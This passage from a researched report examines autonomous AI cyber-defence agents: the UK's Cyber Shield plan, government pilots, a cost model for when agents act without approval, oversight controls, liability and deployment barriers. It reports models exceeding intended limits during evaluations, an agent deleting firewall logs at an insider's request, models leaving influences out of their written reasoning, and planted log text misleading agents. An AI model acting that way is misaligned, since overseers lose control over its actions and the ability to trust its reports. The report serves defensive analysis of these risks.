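2. Federated agents with a secure means of cooperation.
3. Automated workflows that discover weaknesses and mitigate them on a scale people could not manage.
4. Sharing between organisations, so that one agent can act on what another has learned.
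5. National scanning of critical UK internet addresses to find exposed systems.
6. Automated measures that take effect nationwide, such as blocking malicious domains.

ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'* adds that the agents would need sound foundations in data, identity, cyber security and regulatory compliance.

These functions are at very different stages. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs pointed out, in comments published by IT Brief UK, that the NCSC already scans at national level under its Active Cyber Defence programme. The NCSC says other functions still need "significant progress in research".

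The first condition is probably the hardest to meet. The accounts of the plan give no error rate or test that an agent would have to pass, whereas Microsoft at least publishes a minimum confidence level for its containment actions. Explainability is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because a clear explanation of a useless firewall rule could mislead a human reviewer, just as correct wording misled COHORT's reviewing agent. Red agents need a separate test, since a probe that is harmless to an office server might stop an old controller in a waterworks.

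The NCSC also calls the shield "sovereign", although the best-known frontier models (the most capable available) are American. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model became temporarily unavailable after a US government order, according to teiss' *NCSC unveils AI-powered Cyber Shield initiative for UK cyber defence*. If every agent in the federation ran on one foreign model, a similar order could disable them all.

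### What practitioners doubted

Most of the practitioners who commented in July welcomed the aim, but they objected mainly that many British organisations lack the basic security the agents would depend on. Michael Jepson, who runs penetration testing at CybaVerse, told Computer Weekly that testers commonly find weak passwords, poorly enforced multi-factor login, bad configurations and little monitoring. Jepson thinks many breaches come from failures of process that an agent would not flag.

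Krell also argued in CPO Magazine's *“Cyber Shield,” Britain’s Agentic AI Cyber Defense Project* that an agent cannot fix a system its owner doesn't know about. Nearly a third of government IT is outdated, according to the National Audit Office, and half of the vulnerable systems had no fully funded plan for repair. In some infrastructure companies, nobody patches the routers between the office network and the industrial equipment because neither team considers them its responsibility. National scanning would help find forgotten machines that face the internet, but not a router deep inside a factory network.

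Kevin Marriott of the training company Immersive asked whether anyone would act on the findings once large-scale scanning began. Michael Adjej of Illumio doubted that public bodies could keep paying for AI on this scale. Pete Luban of AttackIQ expected the hardest part to be getting government and private companies to share intelligence that others could trust and use. Ted Miracco of Approov, which sells mobile security, worried that the project would overlook mobile devices. The other critics also work for security companies, but the objection about basic security matches what the NCSC later found in real attacks.

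Haigh had already conceded in the announcement that the project "faces significant delivery challenges" and that government could not build it alone. CPO Magazine reported that the NCSC had not yet answered questions about when the blueprint would become a working project. In September the NCSC warned in *One does not simply defend agentically* that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers. Two months later, in *Cyber chief*, it blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving longstanding weaknesses open and called for urgent investment. The July critics had made much the same argument, though the agency was not replying to them.

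### Funding and tests by December 2026

The complaint that the project had no budget was correct until October, when HM Treasury committed £60 million to Cyber Shield in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). This included a £25 million challenge fund for British AI and security companies. The remaining £35 million is modest for a national system, given that research on agents under the military's ARCD programme had cost over £20 million. The government also planned to scope a regulatory sandbox, where companies could test agentic security tools under supervision. A separate £70 million would pay for a National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability (NERV) Centre, which will use AI to look for weaknesses across infrastructure and the wider economy.

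HM Treasury did not give a deployment date or say how much human oversight there would be (Stan, 2026, *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*). In *UK’s £130M cybersecurity push faces a readiness problem*, Galbraith (2026) argued that the two programmes' success would depend on execution as well as technology.

The government originally planned to publish its wider national cyber plan by the end of 2025 but postponed it several times, according to Martin (2026), in *UK’s long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again*. The plan appeared on 9 December 2026 with more than 40 measures. The Cabinet Office's *Security Minister issues Call to Action at a moment of “national reckoning”* (2026) lists Cyber Shield among them, with the same £60 million. Another measure would change the Computer Misuse Act so that security companies can test an organisation's defences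 without fear of prosecution, which could matter for red agents if private companies operate them.

Meanwhile, government teams had tried out the work that red agents would do. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month of weekly sessions in which staff from nine government organisations used frontier models to search the government's public code. The centre is a partnership between the NCSC and DSIT, the two bodies behind Cyber Shield, but it ran the pilot under a different programme, the Government Cyber Action Plan.

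Each team built its own tools. One team passed every code repository through six AI agents in sequence, each challenging the previous agent's conclusions. A staff member then checked every line and dealt with the false positives. Another team ran conventional scanners first, then used models to investigate the results and combine separate weaknesses into possible attack routes.

The teams reported 407 findings, some of which departments already knew about and had mitigated in other ways. They fixed all the critical ones and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407. In one repository, which supported an important government service, an outsider could post a specially written comment to run their own code on the machine that builds the software. An attacker might then have stolen access tokens and tampered with the repository's code. The cause was an old automated workflow, so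 AI can find some of the configuration faults that Jepson had in mind, but it can't stop staff from choosing weak passwords.

The models cost £13,000 to run, or about £32 per finding. This excludes the participants' time, which was probably the larger expense, since the centre found that agents produced findings far faster than people could check them. The centre also concluded that "finding isn't the same as fixing", because each repair still had to go through the usual review. The result was more encouraging for sovereignty, because many models near the frontier scanned code about equally well when they had well-designed software around them. A team that lost access to one model could probably switch to another, at least for this task.

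The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says two pilots identified and addressed over 1,000 vulnerabilities, and promises to extend the work. It also calls them "potential" vulnerabilities. The pilots probably closed far fewer serious holes, because the first pilot counted many kinds of finding. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre planned a second phase with more departments and code that is not public.

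In related work, the AI Security Institute (AISI) spent two weeks testing whether models could find configuration mistakes in its own cloud systems, as *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* explains. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduces guidance it wrote with the NCSC on using AI to harden systems, detect threats and automate responses. In October, the two organisations were still working out how the country should respond to a serious incident involving AI agents. A federation of defence agents would need such a procedure too, in case its own agents caused the incident.

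### Three differences from NATO's agent

AICA answers to one military controller and makes its own decisions when the radio link fails. A Cyber Shield agent would answer to the organisation that owns it, within limits that government bodies or regulators might also set. The agent can normally reach that organisation, so it need not treat silence as permission to act. However, its owner and the government could give it conflicting orders.

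AICA has administrator powers over the computer it runs on and is allowed to delete software there. The actions planned for the Cyber Shield range from containing a breach in one organisation to blocking domains for the whole country. Blocking a domain is easier to reverse than deleting software, but wrongly blocking one nationwide would affect far more people.

NATO's design led to at least two prototypes, AICAproto21 and the one at Cyber Coalition. The British pilots for the red half of Cyber Shield produced working tools that find flaws and leave the decisions to people. For the blue half, the funding announcements of October and December name no working agent. The NCSC's annual review, in *Cyber Shield* (2026), describes the project as a programme "to build agentic detection, analysis and response".

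## When an agent should act without human approval

The published accounts of Cyber Shield do not specify which actions its agents could take without human approval. Every organisation that runs a defence agent has to decide this, and the answer depends on how much harm the agent could do by acting on a false alert and how much harm a real attack could do by spreading while the agent waits for a person.

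### Comparing the cost of the two mistakes

Let p be the probability that an alert is a real attack, D the extra loss from waiting for a person, and C the cost of acting wrongly. The expected loss is (1 − p)C if the agent acts at once and pD if it waits. Acting at once is better under the condition already given for a connected company:

pD > (1 − p)C, which is the same as p > C ÷ (C + D)

This assumes, as before, that the person always decides correctly. The formula leaves out the harm done before the alert, because neither choice can prevent it.

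Suppose a company's monitoring software examines 100,000 events a day, and 10 of them belong to attacks. It flags 99% of the attacks and, by mistake, 0.1% of the harmless events. On an average day that makes 9.9 real alerts and about 100 false ones, so

p = 9.9 ÷ (9.9 + 100) ≈ 9%

Whether the agent should isolate the machine behind one of these alerts depends on the machine and the time of day. The sums in this table are invented.

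| Machine and time | C | D | Threshold for p | Expected loss if the agent acts | Expected loss if it waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop at night, nobody on duty | £5,000 | £200,000 | 2.4% | £4,550 | £18,000 |
| Server that takes customers' orders, at night | £500,000 | £200,000 | 71% | £455,000 | £18,000 |
| Laptop in office hours, analyst answers within minutes | £5,000 | £2,000 | 71% | £4,550 | £180 |

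The agent should isolate the laptop at night and wait in the other two cases, although the alert is equally reliable in all three. A company therefore has to decide whether the agent may act without approval for each kind of action, rather than for the agent as a whole, and may need different rules for day and night.

Even in the first case, about ten of every eleven isolations would be mistakes. Isolating machines is still worthwhile only because waiting overnight during one real attack does as much harm as 40 wrong isolations. Employees whose laptops are repeatedly cut off from the network may not accept that reasoning. A product that acts only at 99% confidence or higher would meet all three thresholds and annoy far fewer people, but it would leave the less obvious attacks to the analysts.

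The result also depends on the detector's error rate. If the software flagged 0.5% of harmless events instead of 0.1%, p would fall to 1.9% and the agent should wait even at night. An error of that size is realistic, since the false alert rate in the Swedish test of trained defenders was more than three times the rate the better agent had trained with. A company can measure p by checking past alerts on its own network and estimate C from earlier outages. D is harder to estimate, because it depends on how far an attack would have spread if nobody had stopped it.

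### Who wants agents to act alone, and who objects

Advocates of autonomy mostly cite speed. Aubley (2026) writes in *Autonomous AI Defense* that autonomous AI lets defenders detect and repair threats at machine speed, and that it is time to take AI "off the leash". Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026) at the US Army Cyber Institute write in *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* that they expect defenders to face attacks that advance as fast as a language model can produce text. If such an attack finishes before anyone reads the alert, D is nearly all the harm the attack does.

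The number of agents matters too. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026), a report from the Black Hat security conference, predicts that companies will soon deploy AI agents by the thousands and notes that experts do not always recommend human approval. If Kott, who led the NATO group, is right that a competent agent makes better decisions than a person, the rule's main assumption is wrong, and waiting for approval delays action without improving the decision.

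Dave Chismon of the NCSC makes the most persuasive case on the other side. In the NCSC's September post, he quotes the security researcher Halvar Flake, who said that offensive problems are technical and defensive problems political. A defender has to find money to replace an old server, agree on a time for patching, or get a firewall change approved when nobody is sure what it will break. Heaton (2026), in *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers*, adds that these are questions about priorities and who takes the blame when something stops working.

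Chismon's argument implies that an agent applying the rule can estimate p from logs and network traffic, but that these omit much of what determines C. The logs won't show that the finance team has to finish the payroll by four o'clock, or that the company has promised a customer no interruptions this week, but a person can find out with a phone call.

The second objection concerns the agents' reliability. Martin reports that over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. The incidents show that an agent can exceed the limits its operators intended, although none of these models was defending a system. Despite their concern about speed, Dotterrer and colleagues describe a "control deficit", in which agents' abilities are growing faster than people's ability to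 secure, trust and govern them. They also point out that one attacker can deploy an offensive agent with very little infrastructure, while a defender has to connect the agent to many systems, test it and coordinate its use across an organisation.

Official agencies have mostly advised caution. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the other Five Eyes intelligence partners (Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States), advises organisations to use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

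Much of the disagreement disappears once the two sides specify an action. Speed is a strong reason to let an agent isolate a laptop or end a suspicious login session without approval, because a mistake would do little harm and staff can estimate that harm in advance. It is a weak reason to let an agent wipe a server or rewrite firewall rules, since a mistake there would do great harm, and how much depends on facts that only people know. Dotterrer and colleagues' review of the technology supports this distinction. They find that agents trained by reinforcement learning are good at quick decisions, such as choosing a containment action, but struggle when a decision requires understanding the context or the network is unfamiliar.

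### When approval becomes a formality

Approval protects a company only if the reviewer examines each request. The software in the example above produces about 110 alerts a day. If each takes ten minutes to check, an analyst would need more than 18 hours to check them all. An analyst working a single shift will either leave requests waiting, which raises D, or start approving them unread.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment in which students performed a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, the students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the instruments. Some students also followed a wrong recommendation from the aid when reliable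 instruments contradicted it.

Both errors can occur in cyber defence. An analyst may approve isolating a healthy server because the agent recommended it, or overlook a second infected computer because the agent did not mention it. However, the participants were not security analysts, and the aid was far simpler than a modern agent, so the percentages may not apply to cyber defence.

The decision rule can include an imperfect reviewer. Let f be the share of false alerts that the reviewer wrongly approves. Acting at once is then better when

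pD > (1 − p)(1 − f)C

If the reviewer approves everything, f is 1 and the right-hand side is zero. Approval then only adds delay, as the critics argue. But in both of the cases where the agent should wait, a reviewer who catches just 4% of the false alerts is enough to justify the delay.

An overloaded analyst who closes alerts to clear the queue may dismiss real attacks, which can do more harm than approving too much. Suppose the analyst in the office-hours case catches every false alert but dismisses 5% of real attacks, and each dismissed attack costs the company £1 million. The expected loss from waiting then rises from £180 to about £4,680 per alert, slightly more than the £4,550 lost by acting at once.

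One reply to the critics is to ask people to make fewer decisions. If only five of the 110 daily alerts concern important servers, an analyst can check those in under an hour while the agent handles the laptops alone. Holding people accountable also seems to help. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka and colleagues found that participants made fewer automation bias errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Adding a second reviewer is less promising, because in another of the group's experiments two-person crews were about as prone to automation bias as people working alone.

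A company can also estimate f by slipping a few plainly wrong proposals into the approval queue and measuring the share that analysts approve. Airports test their security staff in a similar way, by projecting images of fake weapons onto X-ray screens. If the estimate is close to 1, the company should either lighten the analysts' workload or stop counting their approval as a safeguard.

The people who did well in the Swedish test made their own decisions from the alerts and logs, which is different from judging an agent's recommendation. A company might get better decisions by showing analysts the evidence before the agent's proposal, although this would take longer.

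### Control without approving each action

*Security teams can give AI more room to act* (Gibson, 2026) reports that many security teams are working out how far AI can investigate and respond without someone approving each step. Instead of approving each action, teams can limit what the agent can do or make its mistakes easier to stop and correct, though each method leaves some mistakes uncaught.

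| Control | What it does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Limits set in advance | Allows only actions that people have chosen beforehand | A permitted action in the wrong circumstances |
| Reversible actions | Lets staff undo a mistake | Harm that happens before the undo |
| Caps on scope or spending | Restricts how many machines the agent can affect, or how much it can spend | A mistake about one vital machine |
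| Shutdown | Stops further actions | Actions the agent has already taken |
| Logs and later review | Show what went wrong, so that staff can change the rules | The first occurrence of any mistake |
| The model's written reasoning | Gives a reason for each action | Influences the model did not write down |

Operators can let an agent act without approval within limits set in advance. The Five Eyes guidance describes a hypothetical agent that installs software updates and can write to almost any file on the company's computers. An insider asks it to apply a security patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both, which deletes evidence that investigators might need. Narrower permissions would have prevented this, but even narrow permissions don't show whether it is a bad time to isolate a particular server. Lists of permissions also go out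 of date as the network changes.

Limits work best when separate software enforces them. An agent on a long task may compress its earlier notes to save space and lose an important instruction. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the NCSC advises operators to repeat critical instructions for this reason, and not to rely on instructions alone.

**Reversible actions.** A milder action reduces C and so lowers the threshold for acting. In the office-hours case, the agent could block the laptop's connection to one suspicious address instead of isolating it. If a wrong block costs £100 and a correct one still prevents the £2,000 loss, the threshold drops from 71% to 4.8%. The agent should then block the address immediately and let the analyst decide whether to isolate the laptop. The block prevents much less if the intruder has a second address ready.

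Undoing an action also may not undo its effects. Staff can reconnect the order server in seconds, but customers who went elsewhere in the meantime may not come back. An attempt to undo an action can itself fail if a computer cannot receive the fix, as happened in the CrowdStrike outage.

A cap on how many machines an agent may isolate limits the cost of its mistakes. If it may isolate at most five laptops an hour, and each wrong isolation costs £5,000, its mistakes can cost at most £25,000 an hour. The loss could be higher if one of the five laptops is far more important than the others. A cap also limits the agent's response to a large attack. An intruder who controls 50 laptops will still control 45 after the first hour, and might deliberately trigger false alarms to use up the cap. When the agent reaches its cap, it should therefore call a person rather than simply stop.

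Spending caps have a similar weakness. Every step a language model takes costs money, so a company may want to limit an agent's daily bill. The Five Eyes agencies describe "sponge" attacks, which feed a system inputs designed to consume as much computing power as possible. Such an attack could use up a capped agent's budget and leave the network without the agent's protection.

The NCSC says that an operator should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. According to Turner, the operator may have to restrict the agent's network access and cut its connection to the underlying model, as well as stop the AI program. None of these steps removes a firewall rule that the agent has already installed, so staff also need a list of its recent changes. The system must also confirm that it has carried out the order. The CAGE 4 simulator did not do this, and silently discarded commands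 to busy agents.

Shutting down a defence agent, unlike most other agents, can help an attacker. Operators who stop it in the middle of an attack need another defence ready, such as a playbook or an analyst who can take over. Otherwise an intruder could benefit from making the agent behave so oddly that its operators switch it off.

**Logs and later review.** The Five Eyes agencies warn that an agent's logs can be enormous, repetitive and badly structured, and that its tools may act outside the part of the system that the company monitors. In another of their invented cases, an attacker takes over a minor tool connected to a purchasing agent and uses the agent's privileges to approve payments. The log entries look legitimate because a trusted agent made them. The agencies recommend preventing agents from writing to the logs and using several independent monitoring systems to check the agents'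 reports. These measures make the logs more trustworthy, but reviewing them later cannot undo damage such as a wiped disk.

A language-model agent can explain each action in writing, which makes review much easier, but the explanation may leave out what influenced the action. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to questions. When the models used a hint to reach their answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Newer models have replaced both, so the exact rates are out of date.

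A defence agent could likewise isolate a server because of a line that an intruder had planted in a log, then justify the decision with other evidence. The Five Eyes agencies warn that an agent may misrepresent its actions, and recommend software that flags differences between the agent's stated intentions and its behaviour. Investigators can use the agent's written reasoning as a lead, but should rely on separate records of what it read and which commands it ran.

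### Official guidance in 2026

The Five Eyes guidance, which CISA and its partners released on 1 May 2026, states that system designers or operators should decide when an action needs human approval, and should never leave that decision to the agent. This fits the decision rule, because an agent that set its own values for C and D could choose values that let it act without approval.

The agencies tell organisations to sort an agent's possible actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to require a person's approval before high-impact ones. They list resetting systems, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records among the actions where a mistake could do serious harm. They also say a person should review any request to delete logs before it is carried out. For actions with moderate stakes, they suggest approval by several agents. This check is weaker if the agents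 miss the same errors, as happened in COHORT when the reviewing agent approved firewall rules that had no effect.

An agent that is uncertain should stop and ask a person. NATO's AICA, however, may have nobody to ask, so it takes the lack of a reply as permission to act.

Taken literally, the advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks would exclude much of incident response, such as isolating an order server or restoring a machine from a backup, neither of which is low-risk. Agents could still investigate, recommend and perhaps take small steps that staff can easily reverse. But the guidance is mainly about agents built on language models. It need not conflict with the FBI's later advice to automate core containment, because a fixed playbook can handle that.

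The NCSC issued interim advice on 20 August, after several incidents in which AI models and agents took unauthorised actions. Formal guidance will eventually replace it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The agency tells organisations to work out how much autonomy an agent needs, then write down the "red lines" it must not cross. Riskier uses need human oversight, real-time monitoring and a named person or group responsible for the agent.

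The NCSC advises running every agent in a sandbox, an environment that controls which systems it can reach, with network connections blocked by default where possible. This is awkward to apply to a defence agent, which has to reach every machine it might isolate, so its sandbox must have many openings. A company can limit what the agent does through these openings by allowing it to send only a few kinds of command, through a separate program that checks each one.

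The NCSC also suggests running experiments in office hours at first, when more people are watching, and extending them to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. This is sensible for testing, but it delays autonomy on nights and weekends, when it is most valuable. In the example above, the agent should act alone at night and wait during the day. A company could have the agent record in office hours what it would have done, and compare those decisions with the analysts' before allowing it to act at night.

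### Who is responsible for the damage

The NCSC says people remain accountable for deploying an agent, for the access and safeguards they gave it, and for the consequences. In its summary of the Five Eyes guidance, which New Business reprinted, the NCSC also says an agent is not ready for use if its owner cannot understand, monitor or contain what it does. This is advice rather than law, and the legal position comes mostly from general rules on contracts, negligence, data protection and defective products.

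An agent is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian small-claims tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that its website chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to compensate a customer whom the chatbot had misled. The decision does not bind other courts, but a company that blamed its defence agent for an outage would face the same difficulty. Similarly, international law attributes the conduct of armed forces to their state, whether or not they act through software.

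Both mistakes in the decision rule can have legal consequences for the company that runs the agent. British and EU data protection law requires organisations to protect personal data with appropriate security and treats its accidental loss or destruction as a breach. A company could therefore be at fault if its agent wipes patient records by mistake, or if it leaves an intruder in the system while waiting for approval. Documenting the reason for each threshold would help the company show that it took reasonable care.

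Outsiders harmed by an agent's action may find it hard to recover their losses. Suppose a hospital's agent wrongly blocks a supplier's domain and the supplier loses a week of orders. English negligence law generally compensates lost profit only when it follows from injury or damage to property, so the supplier would probably need a contract that covered the loss.

Contracts also largely decide what a customer can claim from the agent's maker, and they usually cap the amount. After the 2024 outage, Delta Air Lines sued CrowdStrike over losses it estimated at about $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers had said that the contract limited its liability to less than $10 million. In May 2025 a judge in Georgia allowed Delta to pursue a claim of gross negligence, which such caps often do not cover. The case concerns a faulty update, but a customer whose agent shut down the wrong servers would probably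 face the same kind of clause.

The EU's Product Liability Directive of 2024 makes it easier to claim against software makers, because it treats software as a product and does not require the victim to prove negligence. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. But only individuals can claim, and the directive does not cover property or data used exclusively for professional purposes. If a defective agent shut down hospital equipment and injured a patient, the patient might have a claim, but the hospital would have to rely on its contract for its own losses. Britain's equivalent law dates from 1987 and does not clearly cover software supplied without a physical product.

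The EU's AI Act addresses automation bias, though mostly not for these agents. Under the Act, people who oversee high-risk AI systems must be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely on them too much. Safety components of critical infrastructure count as high-risk, but the Act's preamble excludes components used only for cyber security. A defence agent in a power station could therefore fall outside the oversight requirement, even though a wrong shutdown there might be as dangerous as a fault in a safety component.

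Within a company, the blame may fall on the analyst who clicked "approve". The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" (2019) for a person who is blamed for a system they had little control over. An analyst with 110 requests to answer in one shift would be in that position. The NCSC's summary says that the people responsible for an agent should have both the power and the incentive to intervene. For this analyst, that power would include having enough time to read the requests.

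## Why so few designs became working systems

Organisations only have to settle who approves an agent's actions, and who takes the blame for them, once they have an agent to install. Most designs never got that far. How far each one got depends on what counts as implemented, and the word can mean anything from a laboratory demonstration to software that cuts off a company's computers at night. Six levels separate these meanings:

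1. **Described.** A design exists on paper, without working code.
2. **Prototyped.** Some of the parts run, but nobody has measured how well they defend a network.
3. **Tested in simulation.** The agent has faced attacks in a simplified software model.
4. **Tested on a representative network.** It has run on real operating systems or equipment that no organisation depends on.
5. **Used with human approval.** It does real work, and a person accepts or rejects the important changes.
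6. **Used without human approval.** It changes live systems by itself.

| Case | Highest level | What the software does at that level |
|---|---|---|
| NATO's AICA, as designed | 1 | Plans, carries out and revises a whole defence |
| AICAproto21 | 2 | Answers an indication of attack with one defensive action |
| AICA prototype at Cyber Coalition | 4 | Mainly advises a human team |
| Agents for Protected Core Networking | 1 | Defend a military network together |
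| British ARCD agents for ships and drones | 4 | Contain infections; the ship's agents also repair |
| KEEP and H-MARL Expert (CAGE 4) | 3 | Choose a sequence of responses |
| Trained defenders in the Swedish test | 4 | Shut down or cut off machines |
| Mayhem | 5 | Finds flaws (in DARPA's contest it also patched them, at level 4) |
| AI Cyber Challenge systems | 5 | Find flaws and write patches for maintainers to judge |
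| Playbooks | 6 | Run a fixed sequence |
| Microsoft's automatic attack disruption | 6 | Chooses a containment step |
| Darktrace's autonomous response | 6 | Blocks unusual connections or quarantines a device |
| Gao and colleagues' recovery agent | 2 | Plans a whole recovery from recorded logs |
| Language models in Cyberwheel | 3 | Choose where and how to defend |
| COHORT and the *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* defenders | 4 | Change or defend a test network |
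| Microsoft's Perception | 5 | Investigates attacks and recommends a response |
| Autonomous Cyber Defense Framework | 1 | Lets a model investigate while fixed rules decide |
| Cyber Shield, blue agents | 1 | Contain and repair across organisations |
| British government pilots of red-agent work | 5 | Find flaws for staff to check and fix |

The scale measures use, not ability. A playbook at level 6 may only disable an account, while an agent at level 4 plans the repair of a network. Everything at level 6 either follows a fixed sequence or makes a narrow choice about containment, and no agent that composes a whole response is known to have reached that level. Published evidence may understate military use, because an armed force with a working agent would have good reason to keep it secret.

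### The 2023 study and its six requirements

The joint study by CSET and the Alan Turing Institute, *Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Lohn, Knack and colleagues, 2023), looked for systems in use and found none. Its researchers reviewed three years of literature on AI and cyber security in Britain, the United States and Australia. For a second review, they trained a classifier to search a collection of over 270 million scientific publications. They also interviewed 23 experts from government, industry, universities, defence research and international law, and ran some of the CAGE agents. They gathered this evidence between November 2022 and January 2023.

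The conclusion that nobody had deployed such a system operationally depends on a strict definition. To qualify, a system must "independently compose and implement" its courses of action without direct human tasking. This excludes playbooks, and probably products that choose a single containment step. The machines in the final of DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge ran without any human help, but CSET called their techniques "not particularly autonomous" because people had prescribed most of them.

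One reason given in the literature is that researchers had applied reinforcement learning to detecting attacks five times as often as to responding to them, and the agents that did respond worked on very small problems. In the second CAGE contest, the defender had 158 possible actions across 13 computers, and the winning agent considered only 36 of them. An agent that plays the video game Dota 2 can consider about 80,000 actions. A real network offers far more than the contest did. Even ten computers, each running ten programs with ten security settings, have 1,000 settings to change.

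The experts named six requirements for a system that organisations could trust. Later work bears on each of them.

| Requirement | Meaning | Evidence since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptability | The agent copes as threats change | KEEP's losses grew about sixfold when the attacker changed its priorities |
| Auditability | It records its decisions and reasons | Language models explain themselves in writing, but can leave out what influenced them |
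| Directability | Operators can redirect or stop it | Staff can release a device that Defender has isolated; the CAGE 4 simulator silently drops some orders |
| Observability | Operators can see the situation and how well the agent performs | Only 17% of teams in a SANS survey formally tracked false positives |
| Security | Attackers cannot steal or take over the agent | Text planted in a log can mislead a language model |
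| Transferability | It works on networks that differ from its training | The Swedish agents still stopped attackers after the move, but mishandled false alerts |

Researchers have made progress on transferability. In 2023 CSET could not say how anyone would add a computer to a network defended by a trained agent, because the agent's neural network was built for a fixed number of machines. Graph-based agents such as KEEP have since solved that problem in simulation. Language models changed the field more because they need no training on a particular network. Companies can now buy agents that investigate an attack from start to finish.

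The main finding still seems to hold under the study's own definition. Perception comes closest to an exception, but it needs human approval for its most serious actions.

### What published agents lacked

Vyas, Mavroudis and Burnap (2025), in *Towards the Deployment of Realistic Autonomous Cyber Network Defence*, turned the question of readiness into a checklist. They shortlisted 132 papers, kept 55 and drew up requirements, some of them from NATO's AICA document. They then marked which requirements each piece of work met. These are some of the results for 15 papers whose researchers had built their own test networks, nearly all of them simulated:

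| Requirement for the defending agent | Papers that met it (of 15) |
|---|---|
| Chooses sequences of actions, not single steps | 15 |
| Adapts when machines or subnets come and go | 9 |
| Keeps its performance outside the simulator | 3 |
| Trains against an attacking agent | 3 |
| Explains its decisions | 2 |
| Works with other agents | 2 |
| Keeps learning in service | 0 |
| Faces attacks on its own learning algorithm | 0 |

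Researchers had mostly solved the parts of the problem that can be simulated. The contest winners had similar gaps. The Cardiff agent that won the second CAGE contest, for example, met neither of the requirements in the table's last two rows, could not explain its decisions and had no way to maintain its performance outside the simulator. The training environments also limited what anyone could show. Vyas and colleagues judged that only two of nine free environments supported a move to realistic networks.

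They considered explanations essential because a security operations centre would need to certify an agent before using it. A wrong action might block a harmless user or delete critical documents, and they listed measuring such damage as an open problem.

However, the checklist is a better guide to research gaps than to readiness. It records whether a feature is present, not how well it works. It sets no limit on wrong actions, and it does not require that an operator be able to stop the agent, although CSET's experts had asked for this. Its requirement that agents keep learning in service may even make deployment harder, because guidelines that Mavroudis also worked on warn that such agents are much harder to check. A certifier might therefore see it as an advantage that none of the 15 kept learning.

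### Reviews of language-model agents

In *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 100 peer-reviewed papers on attack and defence, published between January 2023 and March 2026. They concluded that researchers had built agents that can act, but had not yet put firm limits on the agents' authority or made their behaviour auditable.

Part of the problem is that most tests measure only whether the agent completed its task. As Nie and colleagues point out, that does not show whether it stayed within its permissions or based its decisions on the evidence. An agent that restored a server but deleted the logs while doing so could pass such a test and still be unfit for use.

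*LLM agents security duality* (2026) cites a 2025 evaluation in which language models struggled with incident response without structured reasoning and tools, and needed human help to produce useful results. Researchers responded by building teams of agents that imitate a human response team, or by letting agents look up outside information. When Gao and colleagues presented a single agent for the whole response in February 2026, they noted that few had tried to build one.

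*PocketAgents* (2026) describes a design that limits an agent's authority. An investigating agent receives a limited set of evidence and must produce a report in an acceptable form before it can trigger one narrow defensive action. The system records the outcome, even when the investigation fails. According to the paper, the difficulty is recognising suspicious behaviour and then deciding which of it may safely lead to action. The researchers have so far tried the design only on a research testbed.

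### Whether the AI was capable enough

Five explanations could account for the pattern in the table of cases: the AI was too weak, researchers trained it in unrealistic environments, tests could not show that it was safe, organisations would not accept the risk or the liability, or simpler tools were good enough. More than one can be true, and different ones apply at different levels.

AICA is the clearest case of a design held back by weak AI, because in 2019 its designers had no workable way to make it plan. The trained agents of the time were also tiny. CSET counted 20,938 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) across all the neural networks of the agent that won the second CAGE challenge, compared with 8.2 million in the Go program AlphaGo. The winning agent was closer in size to programs that balance a pole on a cart, though a larger network is not always more capable.

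Microsoft's products do not fit this explanation. Automatic attack disruption has more freedom than Perception, although it is older and simpler. If ability were the main obstacle, the more capable product would have more freedom. Weak AI explains why nobody could build AICA in 2019, but it does not explain well why an agent built on a 2026 model still has to wait for approval.

### Unrealistic training

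The Swedish agent that had trained with perfectly accurate alerts mistook ordinary work for attacks, as one would expect if unrealistic training were to blame.

Training an agent in a realistic simulation takes a lot of computing. When CSET measured the computing used to train a CAGE agent, simulating the attacks took about 150 times as much as updating the agent's neural network. A more detailed simulator runs more slowly, which adds to the part of training that already uses the most computing. Training the Dota 2 agent took ten months, and a company's network could change a great deal in that time. Designers also need records of real networks and attacks, which companies tend to treat as trade secrets. Microsoft can test its detectors on its own customers' data, an advantage that university groups lack.

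But COHORT's agents were not trained in a simulator, and more than half of the full team's attempts still failed. Better simulators would therefore help most with agents that are trained in them. Language-model agents need realistic networks mainly for testing.

### Tests that cannot give assurance

The British ARCD programme ran its agents on equipment that closely resembles a warship's. According to QinetiQ, the armed forces still needed standards for accepting such agents before they could deploy them. Without an agreed threshold, even an agent with good results cannot be accepted. CSET's interviewees had asked for acceptance standards two years earlier.

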